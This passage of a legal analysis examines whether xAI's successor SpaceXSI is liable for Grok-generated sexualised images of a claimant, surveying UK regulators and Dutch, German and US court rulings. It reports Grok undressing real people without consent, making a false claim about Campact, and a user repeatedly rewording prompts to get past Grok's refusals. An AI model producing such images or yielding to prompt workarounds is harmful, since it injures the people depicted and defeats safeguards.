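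Parliament has not said that the new criminal offences and Ofcom's powers replace a victim's existing rights against a company, so Asato can still rely on privacy and data protection law. If users alone were responsible, many victims would have no practical remedy. But that is an argument about what the law should be, and a judge cannot make SpaceXSI liable just because the users are hard to find.

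### What the two investigations could prove

Ofcom's case remains open, according to its public page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children, without making findings on it, to concentrate on illegal content. As of that update, it had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out any case for X to answer. It aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

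The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation on 3 February, and this one includes SpaceXSI. According to Ofcom's statement of the same day, the investigation covers Grok's development and deployment. The Commissioner is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The Commissioner has not announced a result.

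An Ofcom finding against X would help Asato only a little. It would concern a different company and law from her claim, and it would cover only illegal content, which may not include the bikini pictures. SpaceXSI might even welcome it as evidence that X was responsible for what stayed online. A decision clearing X would not settle her claim about how Grok made the images.

The Commissioner's decision matters more, because it will apply the same law to the same company. The Commissioner would have to conclude that SpaceXSI was a controller before finding that it broke a controller's duties when Grok altered people's photographs. The regulator's guidance already suggests that developers who run their own chatbots are controllers. A finding about the altered photographs would contradict the argument that only users decided how the data was used, but a finding limited to training would not, because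 users play no part in training.

Even a strong finding against SpaceXSI would not decide Asato's case. English courts generally do not accept another body's conclusions as proof in a civil trial, and SpaceXSI could appeal to a tribunal. Asato would still have to prove what happened to her own data and what harm it caused. The finding would not establish misuse of private information either. A customer's misuse claim against DSG failed even though the Commissioner had already found the company's security inadequate.

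The documents behind the investigation could help Asato more than its conclusion. She has no automatic right to the regulator's file, but during disclosure she can ask SpaceXSI for relevant records it holds, including any it gave the Commissioner about how Grok handled photographs of real people.

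## How courts outside the UK have treated the same argument

The British investigations have not yet determined who is responsible for Grok's images. SpaceXSI has already argued before a judge in the Netherlands that users are responsible, but this did not prevent an order against the company. German courts have considered related questions about a false statement by Grok, song lyrics from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. None of these decisions binds an English court, though a judge may adopt their reasoning if it seems convincing.

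### The Amsterdam ban

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued SpaceXSI, X Corp. and X's Irish company in February 2026. It asked the court to stop Grok from undressing people without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material, but did not seek damages. It used a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge gives a provisional ruling without a full trial. Amsterdam District Court heard the case on 12 March and ruled two weeks later in its *Interim Judgement* (2026).

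The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already tightened Grok's safeguards in January. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies answered that Grok had refused when they tried the same prompts on X. The judge still doubted that the safeguards worked, partly because the companies had also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

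They also argued that the user generates the image and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge held that this did not rule out a ban, because SpaceXSI controlled what Grok could do and so was the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it shared liability for them with the users.

The judge therefore left liability open, so Asato cannot cite the ruling as a decision that SpaceXSI must compensate the people in Grok's pictures. The company could quote the judge's description of it as an "internet intermediary", which suggests a host more than a maker. But the judge also found it plausible that the defendants "unlawfully and culpably contribute" to a climate of online abuse.

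The reasoning is more useful to Asato for the section 167 order she wants, which also concerns what the company must change rather than what it owes her.

The judge banned SpaceXSI from making or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. The company must pay €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. X Corp. and X's Irish company may not offer Grok on X while it breaks the ban on undressing images, and they face the same penalties.

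That ban depends on where the person in the picture lives, not on where the user is. Karlijn Han, a lawyer for Offlimits, told Tech Policy Press that the companies therefore had to stop undressing Dutch people "everywhere" (*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*). Since Grok can't tell from a photograph where a stranger lives, the safest way to comply would be to refuse to undress anyone.

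Like Asato's request for "effective and permanent" measures, the ban requires a result without specifying how to achieve it. The judge did not think this was unfair, reasoning that the companies would owe nothing if the images were as impossible to make as they claimed. That is a good answer to the claim that the filters already work, but not to the objection that no filter is perfect.

The order took effect immediately, but a court could decide differently after a full trial. No appeal appears to have been reported.

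#### What the company said about personal data

Two details of the Dutch case bear on Asato's data protection claim. The first is a passage from the company's European privacy policy, which Offlimits quoted in its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026). Under that passage, X.AI LLC, as SpaceXSI was then called, "is the controller of your personal information" for people in the UK as well as the EU. The Amsterdam judge relied on the policy when deciding that a Dutch court could hear the case.

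Asato's lawyers can use the policy against any suggestion that SpaceXSI was only a processor for its users. The policy is not conclusive, because "your" seems to refer to the person using the service. SpaceXSI could accept that it controls a user's account details and stored prompts but deny that it controls a picture of somebody else.

The judge also recorded as undisputed that Grok had processed the personal data of the man in the undressing video. SpaceXSI is free to take a different position in London, where the facts and the parties are different, but Asato's lawyers would certainly ask why.

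### Hamburg and the Grok account

On 6 August 2025, the Grok account replied to a German X user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. One was Campact, a campaign association, which denied receiving any public money. Campact asked the regional court in Hamburg to stop the company repeating the claim.

In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*) granted an interim injunction on 23 September without a hearing, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the company was responsible for what the AI wrote because the company operated the account. The court added that the company had made the statements its own by presenting them there.

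Grok had been replying to a user, as it was when it made the pictures of Asato, but the court did not discuss the user's responsibility, and there is no record of the company raising it. The company had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on whether the claim about Campact was true. The court's reasoning on responsibility is two sentences long, and it is not known whether the order became final. An English judge would learn little from the order about how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer.

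The Hamburg court's order treated the AI company as the operator of the Grok account. This could matter in London, where SpaceXSI might argue that X published the pictures. But the finding is weak evidence of who ran the account in January, because nobody seems to have contested the point in Hamburg and the arrangements could have changed by then.

The court also rejected the idea that people disregard a statement just because an AI wrote it, noting that Grok describes its own answers as fact-based. SpaceXSI similarly argues that viewers would see the pictures of Asato as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". The comparison is limited because Grok presented its post about Campact as fact, whereas a bikini picture posted in answer to a request is not presented as fact.

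### Song lyrics from simple prompts

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as what the words of a song were, with web search turned off in some tests. ChatGPT produced recognisable versions of the lyrics, some with invented lines. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for ChatGPT's output and that it only supplied them with equipment for making private copies, much as Amstrad had argued about its tape recorders.

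On 11 November 2025, a Munich court rejected the argument that users, not OpenAI, were responsible when ChatGPT reproduced lyrics. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges considered who controlled the copying. They held that users triggered the copying by typing prompts but did not do the copying themselves. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models on the lyrics and designed how the models worked. The users' prompts were simple and contained none of the words that ChatGPT produced.

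German courts treat the user as the copier when an online service records radio programmes on request. The Munich judges said OpenAI's case was different because a language model is not a recording device and its developer has largely shaped what it produces. They also refused to compare OpenAI with hosting platforms.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose how much it had used the lyrics and pay damages in an amount still to be set. The published judgment lists an appeal to Munich's higher regional court, with no date for a decision.

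The Munich ruling is probably the foreign decision most likely to persuade an English judge, because the court looked at what each side had contributed to the output. In the same month, the English judge in the Getty Images case took a similar view of how much control a developer has. But the Munich court applied German and EU copyright rules and had no reason to consider privacy.

SpaceXSI could also quote part of the judgment in its favour. The court said that control might pass to the user if he *provoked* the output, but did not explain exactly what that would take. It evidently did not think GEMA's lawyers had done so, although some of their tests used a version of ChatGPT told to act as an expert that could reproduce lyrics in full. There is a stronger case that a user who tricks a filter has provoked the output.

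The Munich court gave weight to the simplicity of the requests for song lyrics because they left the content to the model. "Put her in a bikini" is just as simple, but it specifies the very thing the woman objects to. The model still has to invent her body, and perhaps her pose, so the Munich reasoning partly supports each side on a plain bikini picture. It helps Asato much more with the details in the video that she says no user requested, because the software supplied those, as it did the lyrics.

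### Google's AI summaries

A different chamber of the Munich court considered AI-generated statements on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of one publisher's online shop with the German word for a scam. The overview's answer to that search was yes. It described dishonest practices and linked the publishers with other firms, a connection that none of the pages it cited made.

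Google argued that it was only a search engine, automatically displaying other people's information in response to a query, and that it had to act only once told of an obvious breach of the law. LG München I (2026) disagreed and granted most of the interim injunction the publishers wanted. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the software had reworded and organised the information and added claims found in none of the sources. Google therefore could not rely on the EU's protection for hosts.

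The judges distinguished this from German rulings that protect ordinary search results, because a search engine can't check every page it links to, whereas Google could compare its own summary with its source pages. An English judge could use the same distinction to explain why *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica*, in which Google escaped liability for an extract from a web forum, does not protect SpaceXSI.

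The Munich judges also worried that the publishers would have no one to sue if Google was not responsible. The publishers could not sue the websites for the false link, since no website had made it. Asato could make the same point about the details that she says no user requested.

Unlike Asato's, this case concerned text that readers might believe, and data protection law did not apply because the claimants were companies. The publishers had also complained to Google before going to court, while nobody is known to have warned SpaceXSI about the first images of her before Grok posted them.

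### Section 230 in the United States

American law protects online services more broadly than the British rules for hosts do. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information someone else provided. In *Taddeo-Waite v. X*, a subscriber sued over a graphic post X had left online. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* that the court held that Section 230 "clearly bars" his claims.

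That claim was about a post somebody else had written. A service loses Section 230 protection for content that it helped to create or develop, even in part. To get that protection for Grok's pictures, SpaceXSI would therefore have to argue that the user alone created them, not just that the user chose the prompt.

No American court is reported to have decided that point in the lawsuits over Grok's images. The early rulings in the cases brought by Ashley St. Clair and by a group of anonymous plaintiffs in California dealt with where the claims should be heard and whether plaintiffs must reveal their names. A ruling for the company on Section 230 would carry little weight in London because Britain has no equivalent law.

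### The company's lawsuit against a user

In the United States, SpaceXSI is suing a Grok user, Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. In its complaint, filed in Texas on 14 July 2026, the company called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The phrase is close to "neutral bystander", which Asato says the company claims to be. The Texas complaint doesn't show what SpaceXSI has told the High Court, but it suggests that her description was plausible.

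The company alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and used misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. According to Stanciuc, the company says that Grok refused at first and that Harwood kept altering his prompts to get around the refusals. Harwood had not publicly responded when the lawsuit became known.

If they are true, this is about the strongest case the company could find for blaming the user, and it is quite different from a one-line request for a bikini picture.

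#### What users agree to

The complaint relies on Grok's terms of service and acceptable use policy. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reproduced the main passages. They ban pornographic likenesses, as well as violating a person's privacy, sexualising children and "undressing or nudifying real persons". The last ban also covers altering someone's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context.

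That rule could create a problem for SpaceXSI in London. If the images of Asato it left online include some that replace her clothes with a bikini, those seem to count as undressing a real person. SpaceXSI may read the rule more narrowly, or the rule may not have been in force in January, when Grok made the pictures. If the rule did apply, the company would have to explain why it left them up.

The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the company against claims arising from their use of Grok, including claims about privacy and about the images it generates. If a woman sued SpaceXSI over an image and won £20,000, the company could use the indemnity to demand that sum, plus its own legal costs, from the user who requested the image.

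SpaceXSI wants the Texas court to enforce this promise against Harwood, claiming that he caused it "significant legal risk and reputational damage", according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). Mike Masnick of Techdirt usually argues that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but he criticised the company for omitting from the complaint its own part in building and promoting the tool. He also saw no sign that Harwood's victims had sued the company, so it was unclear what Harwood would have to repay.

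The indemnity is somewhat at odds with the argument that only users are responsible, because a company that could never be liable for Grok's images would have much less need for users to cover its liability. The clause is not an admission of liability, since it also covers the cost of defeating hopeless claims, and cautious lawyers plan for cases they expect to win. But it concerns who finally pays after the victim has sued the company.

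If Asato won, SpaceXSI could try to use the indemnity against the users who requested the pictures. It might recover more that way than through a claim for contribution, in which the court would decide each side's fair share. But an English court could refuse to enforce such a broad indemnity against a consumer, because unfair terms in consumer contracts do not bind the consumer.

#### Why the terms do not bind Asato

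In English law, a contract can impose duties only on the people who made it. Parliament changed the law in 1999 so that an outsider can sometimes enforce a promise made for her benefit, but two people still can't agree to take away a third person's rights. If a builder's customer promises to pay for any damage to the house next door, the neighbour can still sue the builder, who can then ask the customer for the money. In the same way, a user's promise to take responsibility for Grok's pictures doesn't affect Asato's right to sue SpaceXSI.

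In the United States, the company has tried to enforce terms of service against some of the people in Grok's pictures. It sued St. Clair in Texas, saying that she had broken its terms by suing it in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In the California case, it argues that three of the four plaintiffs accepted X's terms, which send disputes to Texas, by clicking a button marked "Got it". KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that nobody alleges the fourth plaintiff used X, and the images of her did not appear there. Her case shows the limits of this approach, because Grok can make pictures of people who have no account with the company or X.

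Asato had an X account, but according to Offlimits' summons, X's terms for people in the UK are an agreement with its Irish company, not SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI is not reported to have relied on those terms in London. A clause about where users must sue would not decide who was responsible for the images. A clause making users responsible for what they generate would not decide it either, because Asato did not generate the pictures of herself.
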